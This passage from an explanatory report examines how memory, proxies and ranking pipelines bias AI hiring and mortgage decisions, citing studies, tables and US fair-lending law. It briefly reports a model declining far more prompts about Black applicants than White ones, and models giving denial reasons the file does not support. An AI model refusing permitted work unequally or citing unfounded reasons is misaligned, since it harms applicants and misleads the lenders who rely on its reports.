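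To find out whether a recruiter's morning of rejections has biased the screener, the warehouse company should therefore compare that history with another ordinary history. Comparing it with a fresh session would mix the effect of the rejections with the effect of having any conversation at all.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

Stored memory creates a loop. After each exchange, the software writes something to a store, either the exchange itself or a summary composed by the model. When the next request arrives, it retrieves the notes that seem most relevant. The model acts on the request and the notes together, and the software stores the result. In the simplest version, if M is the store, q the request and r the reply at turn t,

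Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

Each reply depends on what the software retrieves from stored memory, so one early reply can influence many later ones even though the weights never change.

Whether a slant grows depends on how strongly the model follows its notes. Suppose the notes produce a gap of b points in the model's decisions, and new notes based on those decisions produce a gap of k × b. If new notes replace the old ones each round, the gap after n rounds is b × kⁿ. A gap of 5 points shrinks to 0.3 after four rounds if k is 0.5, and grows to about 10 if k is 1.2. If the old notes stay in the store, a slant that would otherwise have faded can recur.

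In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) built a hiring agent on GPT-4.1 and gave it the histories of 1,000 simulated recruiters, including which candidates they had shortlisted. When the agent used these histories to rewrite the recruiters' requests, 60.5% of the resulting instructions mentioned a gender preference, which the agent had inferred from the recruiters' past choices.

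The agent also ranked candidates. Gharat and colleagues assigned each place in the list a share of attention, with first place counting twice as much as third. In one test, every list started with ten men and ten women. Before the agent re-ranked the lists using its memory, men had 53% of the attention in lists for recruiters who had previously shortlisted a man and 52% in lists for those who had shortlisted a woman. Afterward, the figures were 58% and 40%.

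Memory probably caused much of that change, but the researchers did not test re-ranking without memory. Recruiters who had shortlisted women were more often hiring for jobs commonly held by women, so GPT-4.1's own stereotypes about those jobs may have contributed. When the researchers removed explicit gender words from the histories and candidate profiles, re-ranking no longer widened the difference between the two kinds of recruiter. Words such as "actress" and "waitress" still revealed some candidates' gender.

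### One hundred turns with a biased user

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested whether a biased user could gradually make a model more biased. They connected six models to three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and simulated 100 turns of conversation. The user asked exam questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a stereotype. One kind of added remark described a woman leader who made a disastrous mistake because she was "overly emotional", while a male colleague stayed calm.

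Every 20 turns, the researchers tested the models on a set of 3,776 scenarios that asked for a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile or a trust rating. Matched scenarios differed only in the person's group, and the set covered nine attributes, including race, age, religion and appearance. The models could use their memories during the tests, but the software did not store the test answers. For each attribute, the researchers measured the spread of the K groups' average scores:

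spread = √[(1/K) Σ (sₖ − s̄)²]

Here sₖ is one group's average score and s̄ is the average across groups. Before any conversation, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 56.2 to Asian people, 51.5 to White people, 42.3 to Hispanic people and 39.0 to Black people, so s̄ is 47.3 and the spread is 6.9. A spread of zero means that all groups have the same average score. The measure works for any number of groups, but it doesn't show which groups score lower, and it rises if a model overcorrects.

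Bias in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed roughly flat over the 100 turns, even with many biased remarks. The larger open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, became more biased, while the small Llama-3.2-3B was resistant. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models are more influenced by context, and that commercial safety training protects the closed models from this effect. The second explanation is less well supported, because with LangMem the spread grew by 2.43 points in Claude Haiku 3, a closed model, and by 2.31 in DeepSeek. The increase also depended on the memory system. DeepSeek's spread grew by 5.65 points with Mem0 but only 1.72 with Letta.

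Bias also spread from one attribute to another. When the remarks concerned a single attribute, bias on a different attribute increased in about 70% of the pairs tested. Remarks about poor people being unreliable, for example, often went with harsher treatment of racial minorities. Random variation alone would produce an increase in about half the pairs. The 70% figure also counts increases of any size, so it doesn't measure how large the spillover was. Remarks about older workers, however, often reduced other biases, perhaps because they focused the model on efficiency.

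These remarks were synthetic and far denser than most users would produce. The rest of the conversation consisted of exam questions, so when a test scenario involved a job candidate, the stereotyped stories may have been the most relevant memories available. A real recruiter's stored memory would contain plenty of other material about candidates. The experiment shows that memory can make a model more biased, but not how fast this would happen in practice.

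### An agent's record of its own decisions

A model can develop a slant even when no user supplies one. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models acted as hiring consultants in an imaginary city with residents from four villages. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job opening and one applicant from each village, chose one, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Applicants from every village had the same chance of success, 90% in the main version. The models still sorted the villages into different kinds of work, more sharply than human participants did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models.

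This can happen if a model simply stays with a village after a success and switches after a failure. With a success rate of p, it hires from the same village 1 / (1 − p) times in a row on average, which is 10 times when p is 0.9. There were four kinds of job and 40 rounds, or about ten openings of each kind, so one early success could give a single village nearly all the jobs of that kind. The model would then rarely try the other villages, even though they were just as good. When p is 0.1, the average run is only 1.1 hires, and the real models did sort the villages less at that success rate.

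Offering the models a bonus for variety reduced the sorting far more than telling them to be fair. The bonus for each hire was 1 / (1 + n), where n was the number of people from the same village already hired for that kind of job. With this bonus, nearly all the models except Gemini sorted the villages less than random hiring would have. But the bonus rewards the model for considering where applicants come from, so it would fail a test of equal treatment. Wu and colleagues also warn that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups differ, for example in education.

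Better information about the candidates also reduced sorting. In a related task about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the sorting score by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. A résumé contains much more than the name of a village, so a real hiring agent would probably sort people less sharply.

### When the memory is about the user

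The people at risk in these experiments are third parties, such as job applicants, but memory can also change how a model treats the user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI call fairness toward the user first-person fairness. Because ChatGPT can remember a user's name, they generated replies to the opening messages of real chats as if the user had a different name. Another language model then compared the replies.

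The study found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% in GPT-3.5-turbo. Across four models, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning. Judgements by the model that compared the replies matched people's well for gender but less well for race. In July 2026, OpenAI still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its system card for GPT-5.6.

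A stored profile contains much more information about a user than a name does. In *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models took a test of emotional understanding with questions such as how Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. The model's memory held either no profile, an advantaged user's profile, or a disadvantaged user's profile. The user's profile should not affect the answer, because the question is about Kevin. Yet both kinds of profile significantly changed accuracy in 11 models, lowering it in ten.

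| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven models performed significantly differently for the two kinds of user, and six of them did better for the advantaged one. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, however, adding any profile reduced performance far more than switching from the advantaged profile to the disadvantaged one. Fang and colleagues used DPO to train two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles. The advantaged user's lead fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in Qwen-3-1.7B, but went from 5.5 to −2.3 in Gemma-2-2B, another case of overcorrection. Both models also became worse at following instructions.

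Models have the same trouble with memories unrelated to social groups. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's taste for strong rhythms and recommends fast tracks to fall asleep to. The researchers asked people and models whether a stored preference applied to a request. When it didn't, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the prompt told the models to check whether the memory was relevant. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, had the lowest score.

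Users also don't clearly prefer answers that draw on their stored memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their stored memories 38.7% of the time and the one that didn't 41.9% of the time. When the prompt told the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so it doesn't cover the many questions where memory changes little.

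### Wanted personalisation and unequal treatment

A person can like a personalised answer without knowing that someone else got a better one, so user preferences can't show whether personalisation is fair. A difference between answers is easiest to defend when it is based on something the user said that is relevant to the request, and hardest when it is based only on the user's group.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise job candidates who were identical except for their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended that men ask for higher salaries than women. The average difference was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest in Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although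 the prompts contained nothing about family or preferences. The study used single requests without memory, but a stored name would give a model the same cue.

This result is compatible with the very low rate of stereotyping that Eloundou and colleagues reported, even setting aside the newer models. Two salary targets a few thousand dollars apart wouldn't look like a stereotype to anyone comparing a single pair of replies, and the pattern appears only in the average of thousands of replies.

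Suppose a woman has told an assistant that she has two young children, and it advises her to negotiate for flexible hours. She may be glad it remembered. An auditor can test whether the advice depends on the children or on her gender by changing only the name and pronouns in her stored profile. If a father with the same profile gets the same advice, the advice is ordinary personalisation.

The salary target is a harder case. A lower figure might predict her pay more accurately if employers offer women less, but it would still be bad advice. People who ask for less tend to receive less, so the prediction would be partly self-fulfilling. The assistant can warn her about the pay gap without lowering her target.

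### Cleaning, expiring or ignoring the memory

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a fixed instruction to ignore stereotypes did little. With LangMem, it reduced the growth in bias by 4% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% in Claude Haiku 3, partly because the models overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups. Tagging the retrieved notes worked better. A separate auditor model, with no memory of its own, read them and attached a warning to any that seemed biased, naming the bias and its direction. The table shows how much the average spread grew over 80 turns with frequent biased remarks.

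| Deciding model | Memory system | No remedy | Tagged by Llama-3.2-3B | Tagged by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

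Growth fell by 43% to 55% with DeepSeek as the auditor, but rose in three of the six cases with the small Llama model. When prompted to check its own notes, DeepSeek could evidently detect a bias that it otherwise absorbed.

The paper's abstract describes tagging notes as the software writes them, but its method section has the auditor check them after retrieval. Checking at write time takes less work, because the auditor reads each note once, and it can keep a biased note out of the loop. But some bias appears only across many notes. A single note that the recruiter shortlisted Daniel is harmless, while twenty similar notes about men can become a preference for men. A deployer could avoid some of this bias by storing the recruiter's stated requirements, such as a forklift licence, and leaving out who got shortlisted.

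Making notes expire limits how long an old remark can affect the model's answers. Ma and colleagues kept every exchange permanently, so their results don't show how much expiry would help. In the simple model of the loop, expiry helps only if k is below 1. Otherwise each new set of notes picks up the slant before the old set expires, and the deployer would have to clear the whole store from time to time.

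Letting users inspect and delete their stored notes is worth doing, but its value is easy to overestimate. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that users often don't edit stored memories or know how much a system has kept about them. In a hiring tool, inspection doesn't protect the applicant, who never sees the notes, and the recruiter who can read them may agree with them. Deleting a note may also leave behind any summary the software has already written from it.

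For decisions about other people, the safest option is to switch memory off and judge each case in a fresh session. This stops earlier applicants and the recruiter's habits from affecting the next decision, though any bias in the weights or system prompt remains. The recruiter's legitimate requirements can go into written criteria that apply to every applicant and that an auditor can read. An agent meant to learn from its past hires would lose that ability, so its deployer might instead give it outcome data organised by qualifications, without names or groups.

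A deployer that keeps memory on has to include it in the paired audit. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) showed that the same prompt can get different answers in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions than in calls to a model with no history. The auditor should copy the memory of a recruiter who has used the product for some time, run both versions of each file against that copy, and stop the software from saving anything between runs.

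## Lending audits and the signals in an applicant's file

All four sources of bias act on the case file, which in lending is a loan application. US lenders report millions of mortgage applications a year under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Researchers can use the public records to test models on real incomes, loan amounts and decisions, but the records leave out credit scores.

A lender that deletes an applicant's race from the file may leave proxies in it. A proxy is a detail that doesn't state a protected attribute but is correlated with it, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Credit scores are proxies because they differ on average between racial groups, but they also help lenders predict which borrowers will fall behind on payments. The racial make-up of a neighbourhood is much harder to justify as a reason to deny someone a loan.

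### How race can survive deletion

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to approve 70% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants with the same finances. If applicants from one neighbourhood are 80% Black and 20% White, and those from another are the reverse, the approval rates were 62% in the first and 68% in the second. If the bank trains a model on these decisions, leaving out race but including neighbourhood, the model will learn to mark down applicants from the mostly Black neighbourhood by 6 points, including the White applicants who live there.

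A language model doesn't need the bank's records, because it has already learned from its training text which details go with which groups. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose one applicant in ten is Black, so the odds are 1 to 9. If an applicant's name and neighbourhood are each six times as common among Black applicants, and the two are unrelated within each group, the odds become

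(1/9) × 6 × 6 = 4

which is a probability of 80%. Deleting the name lowers it only to 40%, still four times the starting figure.

Such an inference matters only if it affects the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann found racial differences inside a model that approved mortgages for both groups at the same rate.

### Real loan records with race added

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024, revised August 2025) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or reject each version and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

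The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A White applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much, or by about 30 points to raise the rate as much. The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved than an otherwise identical White applicant and would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

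Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all available by April 2024. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five also approved fewer of them. Llama 3 8B showed no approval gap because it approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. An audit that discarded the unanswered prompts would miss this difference. In a real product, an unanswered prompt could mean a delay or an extra review.

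Few lenders would put an applicant's race in the prompt, so the researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo with two proxies for race. One was a distinctively Black or White name, and the other was the city with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in the applicant's state.

| Signal in the file | Approval gap (points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 35 |
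| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | Not significant | 6 |

Proxies therefore had a much weaker effect than stated race, but a lender with many customers would still have reason to worry about 10 basis points. Some of the proxies' effect may be due to class rather than race.

Another test used the actual race and credit scores of 1,000 borrowers with approved loans. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average, but the gap shrank to an insignificant 5.5 points after adjusting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. When the prompt stated race, the adjusted gap was 43 points, according to Bowen and colleagues' 2026 conference slides. Omitting race from this file, which had no name or city, removed most of the unequal treatment, but average suggested rates still differed because the borrowers'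 finances did.

Bowen and colleagues also found no significant racial difference in late payments, and concluded that charging Black borrowers more would probably not maximise profit. The late-payment evidence is weak because the estimated difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, when only 9.7% of borrowers were ever late, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

### The same application in two neighbourhoods

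In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) left out the applicant's race and varied the neighbourhood. They started with 8,373 real applications from census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, in five states. They matched each application with a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then ran each application with the details of each tract, using four models and four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

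One prompt had no anti-bias instruction. The others reminded the model to obey fair-lending law, told it to disregard neighbourhood demographics, or gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how much higher each model's denial rate was for the minority-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
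|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Legal reminder | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Disregard neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic tracts in New York and 34.0% of the same applications from White tracts. The averages give every combination equal weight, so California's 44 pairs for Black tracts count as much as its 1,690 pairs for Hispanic tracts. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to about 10.4 points.

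These gaps probably overstate what a typical applicant would face. The prompt stated the tract's minority percentage next to the applicant's income and debts, which may make the model more likely to use it. An ordinary application contains an address, from which the model would have to infer the percentage. Bowen and colleagues came closer to that situation in their city test and found no significant gap in approvals.

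The prompt also contained no credit score, so the models had less financial information. Real lenders had denied all of the original applications. If these models behave like GPT-4 Turbo, whose racial gap was widest for risky loans, the differences would be smaller for stronger applicants.

Tract income is another possible cause, since it could differ by up to 10% between the two versions. A difference that small seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could account for part of the smaller gaps. Changing only the minority percentage would rule it out. The models are also small, and date from 2024 or build on a model from that year, so the results are weak evidence about the systems a lender would buy today.

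### Unequal reasons for the same denial

US lenders have to tell rejected applicants why. Agarwal and colleagues had the models choose from the nine standard reasons in HMDA records, such as debt, credit history, collateral and "Other". They then compared the reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions.

Mistral showed almost no gap in its decisions, but the reasons it gave differed between the minority-tract and White-tract versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it cited an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the White-tract versions. These percentages come from at most 78 pairs, but the difference in "Other" was significant in 11 of the 15 combinations.

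Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. Credit history appeared more often in Llama-Open-Finance-8B's reasons for minority tracts in seven combinations, although the prompt contained nothing about credit. Collateral appeared more often in Llama-3.1-8B's reasons, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions.

A false reason can waste an applicant's time, for example on repairing a credit record that is fine. "Other" is worse in one respect, because it gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that real lenders also cite "Other" more often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. But lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour, so the models weren't simply copying lenders' habits.

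Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that anti-bias instructions make the "Other" problem worse holds for only two of the three instructions. Across all four models, the number of combinations in which "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts rose from 20 out of 60 to 35 with the legal reminder and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the order to disregard the neighbourhood. That order also cut the number of combinations in which minority-tract versions received more reasons, from 47 to 23. With the same order, however, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts.

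### Why an instruction worked in one study and not the other

Bowen and colleagues got a much better result by adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. Suggested rates fell by about 11 basis points for White applicants and 32 for Black applicants.

The most obvious difference is that Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most capable models of its time, while Agarwal and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues also put the instructions in the system message and wrapped every prompt in a chat format that at least three of the models had not been trained on, which they acknowledge may have weakened the instructions. Bowen and colleagues put their instructions right next to the question.

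The type of signal in the file may also matter. A model that has learned anything about discrimination should recognise "Race: Black" as something to ignore. A tract's minority percentage looks more like ordinary data, and a general request to be fair doesn't explicitly exclude it. The explicit instruction to disregard the neighbourhood more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap, but it barely changed the finance model's and slightly increased Qwen's.

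Wording also made a difference in GPT-4 Turbo. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. This fits the weak results Agarwal and colleagues got from their legal reminder. Neither study varied the model, the signal and the wording separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction only with stated race, so it may not work when names or addresses suggest an applicant's race.

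### Race-blind underwriting

Lenders already use automated underwriting systems, conventional programs that recommend whether to approve a mortgage. The main ones follow the rules of government-backed bodies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They can't use race or proxies such as neighbourhood, as Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*

Automated underwriting systems approve a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records that include credit scores, and found that the average Black applicant's score was over 40 points lower than the average White applicant's. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After accounting for the system's recommendation and the applicant's finances, the remaining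 gap in denial rates with White applicants was about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 percentage point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study from the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even the remaining 1 to 2 points may not all be due to discrimination. Lenders can be stricter than the automated system, and the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gap reflects risks missing from their data, such as low savings. They also point out that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market, can cause differences in credit scores, which a race-blind system then passes on.

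A conventional system has a fixed list of inputs, so its designers can leave out neighbourhood. Race-blindness is much harder to guarantee in a language model, because it can respond to anything in the text it receives.

It isn't clear how many lenders let language models make such decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that figure includes many kinds of AI, such as tools that sort documents. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to underwrite mortgages directly with off-the-shelf language models, and use the task to test how the models handle customer data. The more immediate risk may be in chatbots and advice tools, which routinely see customers' names and addresses. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, under rules issued in December 2025 and April 2026.

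### What US law prohibits

Disparate treatment is the legal term for unequal treatment based on a protected attribute. A policy has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but hurts one group disproportionately without a legitimate reason.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in all lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, allowed disparate-impact claims for almost 50 years. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed them in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The bureau argued that the act has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The rule's effective date is July 21, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant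 Changes to Regulation B* (2026), which also notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in enforcement.

On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to stop the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

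Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a legal analysis published by Mondaq, advises them to keep testing for disparate impact. The change to Regulation B matters more for car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

Disparate treatment remains illegal for all of them. A lender whose model charges more when the file states that the applicant is Black would have little defence. A model's response to the applicant's neighbourhood is harder to classify, because disparate treatment usually involves intent and the lender may not have known about the response. A lender that had seen an audit like Agarwal and colleagues' and kept the minority percentage in its prompt would find it difficult to argue that it didn't know.

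The CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002* confirms that Regulation B still covers notices of denial. The reasons in a notice must be specific, and an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking that rule.

### Changing the file and checking the reasons

The easiest remedy is to keep unnecessary signals out of the model's input. Software can remove the applicant's name, race and tract demographics before the file reaches the model, and send the address only to the staff who value the property. This would remove the gap that Agarwal and colleagues measured, except for any part due to tract income, because the two versions of each application would otherwise be identical. The lender should store race separately, where the model can't access it, so that staff can still compare outcomes between groups.

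Lenders can't mask every proxy. In Bowen and colleagues' sample of real borrowers, those with higher credit scores were much less likely to pay late, so a lender that dropped the score would make worse loans. To decide whether to mask a field, the lender can remove it and measure how much the approval gap shrinks and how much worse the model predicts late payment. The lender should drop a field that widens the gap without improving the prediction.

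Lenders can compare whole systems in the same way, which lawyers call a search for less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose two models predict late payment equally well, but one approves 80% of White and 65% of Black applicants, while the other approves 79% and 72%. A lender could choose the second model and apply it to everyone without using any applicant's race in a decision. GPT-4 Turbo with the "no bias" instruction is a real example of such an alternative. The approval gap vanished, while White applicants' approvals depended on credit scores about as much as before.

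Critics object that the lender still considered race when it chose the model. The CFPB raised a similar concern about disparate-impact liability in its final rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection is strongest when a lender accepts worse predictions to narrow the gap, and weakest when the two models are equally accurate.

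Lenders may do best to set interest rates without a language model. GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates predicted late payment better than the rates real lenders charged, but they added almost no predictive power once Bowen and colleagues included the borrower's credit score. The sample contained only approved loans, so the model might be more useful on a wider range of applicants. On this evidence, though, a simple formula based on the credit score would do about as well, and the applicant's name would not affect the result.

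A lender that uses a language model should audit the model's reasons as well as its decisions. When the model denies both files in a pair, the auditor can compare how many reasons each file receives and how often "Other" appears. Software can also block any reason that the file doesn't support, such as credit history when the file contains no credit information. That check needs no demographic data, and it would have caught all the credit-history reasons in Agarwal and colleagues' audit.

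## Hiring tools in use: rankers, vendors and human reviewers

Most hiring products do more than ask a language model for a yes or no. If 5,000 people apply to the warehouse company, its software might handle them in five steps:

1. A parser turns each résumé into fields such as job titles, skills and dates.
2. An embedder ranks the résumés by how close their vectors are to the job description's.
3. A language model reads the top few hundred and scores them.
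4. A cut-off keeps the highest scores.
5. A recruiter reads the remaining résumés, usually with the scores beside them, and decides whom to interview.

The second step is the core of many matching systems, according to Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

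and equals 1 when they point the same way. The embedder has weights of its own, so the product has two sets of weights that could be biased. If the embedder ranks an applicant too low, the language model never reads that résumé, and no change to its system prompt will help.

### How a cut-off magnifies a small difference

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply for jobs through the same product. Its scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the average is 61 for group A and 59 for group B.

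| Share of all applicants who pass | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2,279 | 1,721 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 126 | 74 | 0.59 |

The same 2-point difference in average score passes the four-fifths rule when half the applicants get through, but fails it badly when 1% do. The number of people at each score falls steeply far above the average, so a small shift in a group's scores greatly changes the proportion of that group above a high cut-off. The gap in pass rates still shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 0.5, because hardly anyone from either group passes. An auditor of a very selective tool should therefore report the ratio of the pass rates as well as the gap. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the auditor also needs to use the employer's actual cut-off.

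Selection-rate ratios multiply from one step to the next. If the ranker and the language model each pass group B at 0.85 times group A's rate, each satisfies the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

Yashwant and colleagues tested a ranker with 100 invented candidates, five jobs and nine demographic variations, covering sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the team's tolerances. Results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for how well the ranker put suitable people first. One of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal, so some of the instability probably wasn't bias.

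### Rankers and language models can lean in opposite directions

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the best-known study of embedding models in hiring. It ranked résumés against job descriptions by cosine similarity, varying the names to signal race and gender, and found larger disparities by race than by gender.

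In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues followed the same procedure with three of these embedders and résumés for 16 occupations. In comparisons with Black men, White men made up about 83% of the top-ranked tenth of résumés, for both well-paid and low-paid jobs. With an unbiased ranker, their share would have been about 50%. White men's share was 70% to 77% in comparisons with Asian men and 61% to 77% with Hispanic men.

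These résumés differed in more than names. For example, a Black candidate might have been treasurer of a "Black Student Union" where a White candidate was treasurer of a "Student Union". An extra word unrelated to the job could lower a résumé's similarity to the job description whatever the word means, so part of the difference in results may not be a response to race. Adding an equally irrelevant word to the White résumés would test this.

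Chat models now tend to show the opposite bias, as they did in the 14-model name audit. In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and people of colour slightly higher than White men with the same application. The differences persisted when the researchers changed the prompt or left out the interview transcripts. Chat models may differ from embedders because developers post-train chat models to avoid discrimination, but train embedders mainly to match related texts.

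A product that uses both a ranker and a language model could therefore have two biases that offset each other. If the ranker passes Black applicants at 0.75 times the White rate, and the language model then favours the remaining Black applicants by a factor of 1.33, the final rates will be about equal. But the ranker will still have discarded well-qualified Black applicants, and the language model will have rejected White applicants for no good reason. An employer can detect this only by measuring the pass rates at each step.

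### Does the tool pick the better candidate?

A screener that picked candidates at random would treat every group equally but would not identify the better-qualified ones. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models can tell which of two candidates is better qualified. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

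The table shows how often six of the models picked the stronger candidate, averaged over résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Share of errors that chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 7% |
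| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 6% |

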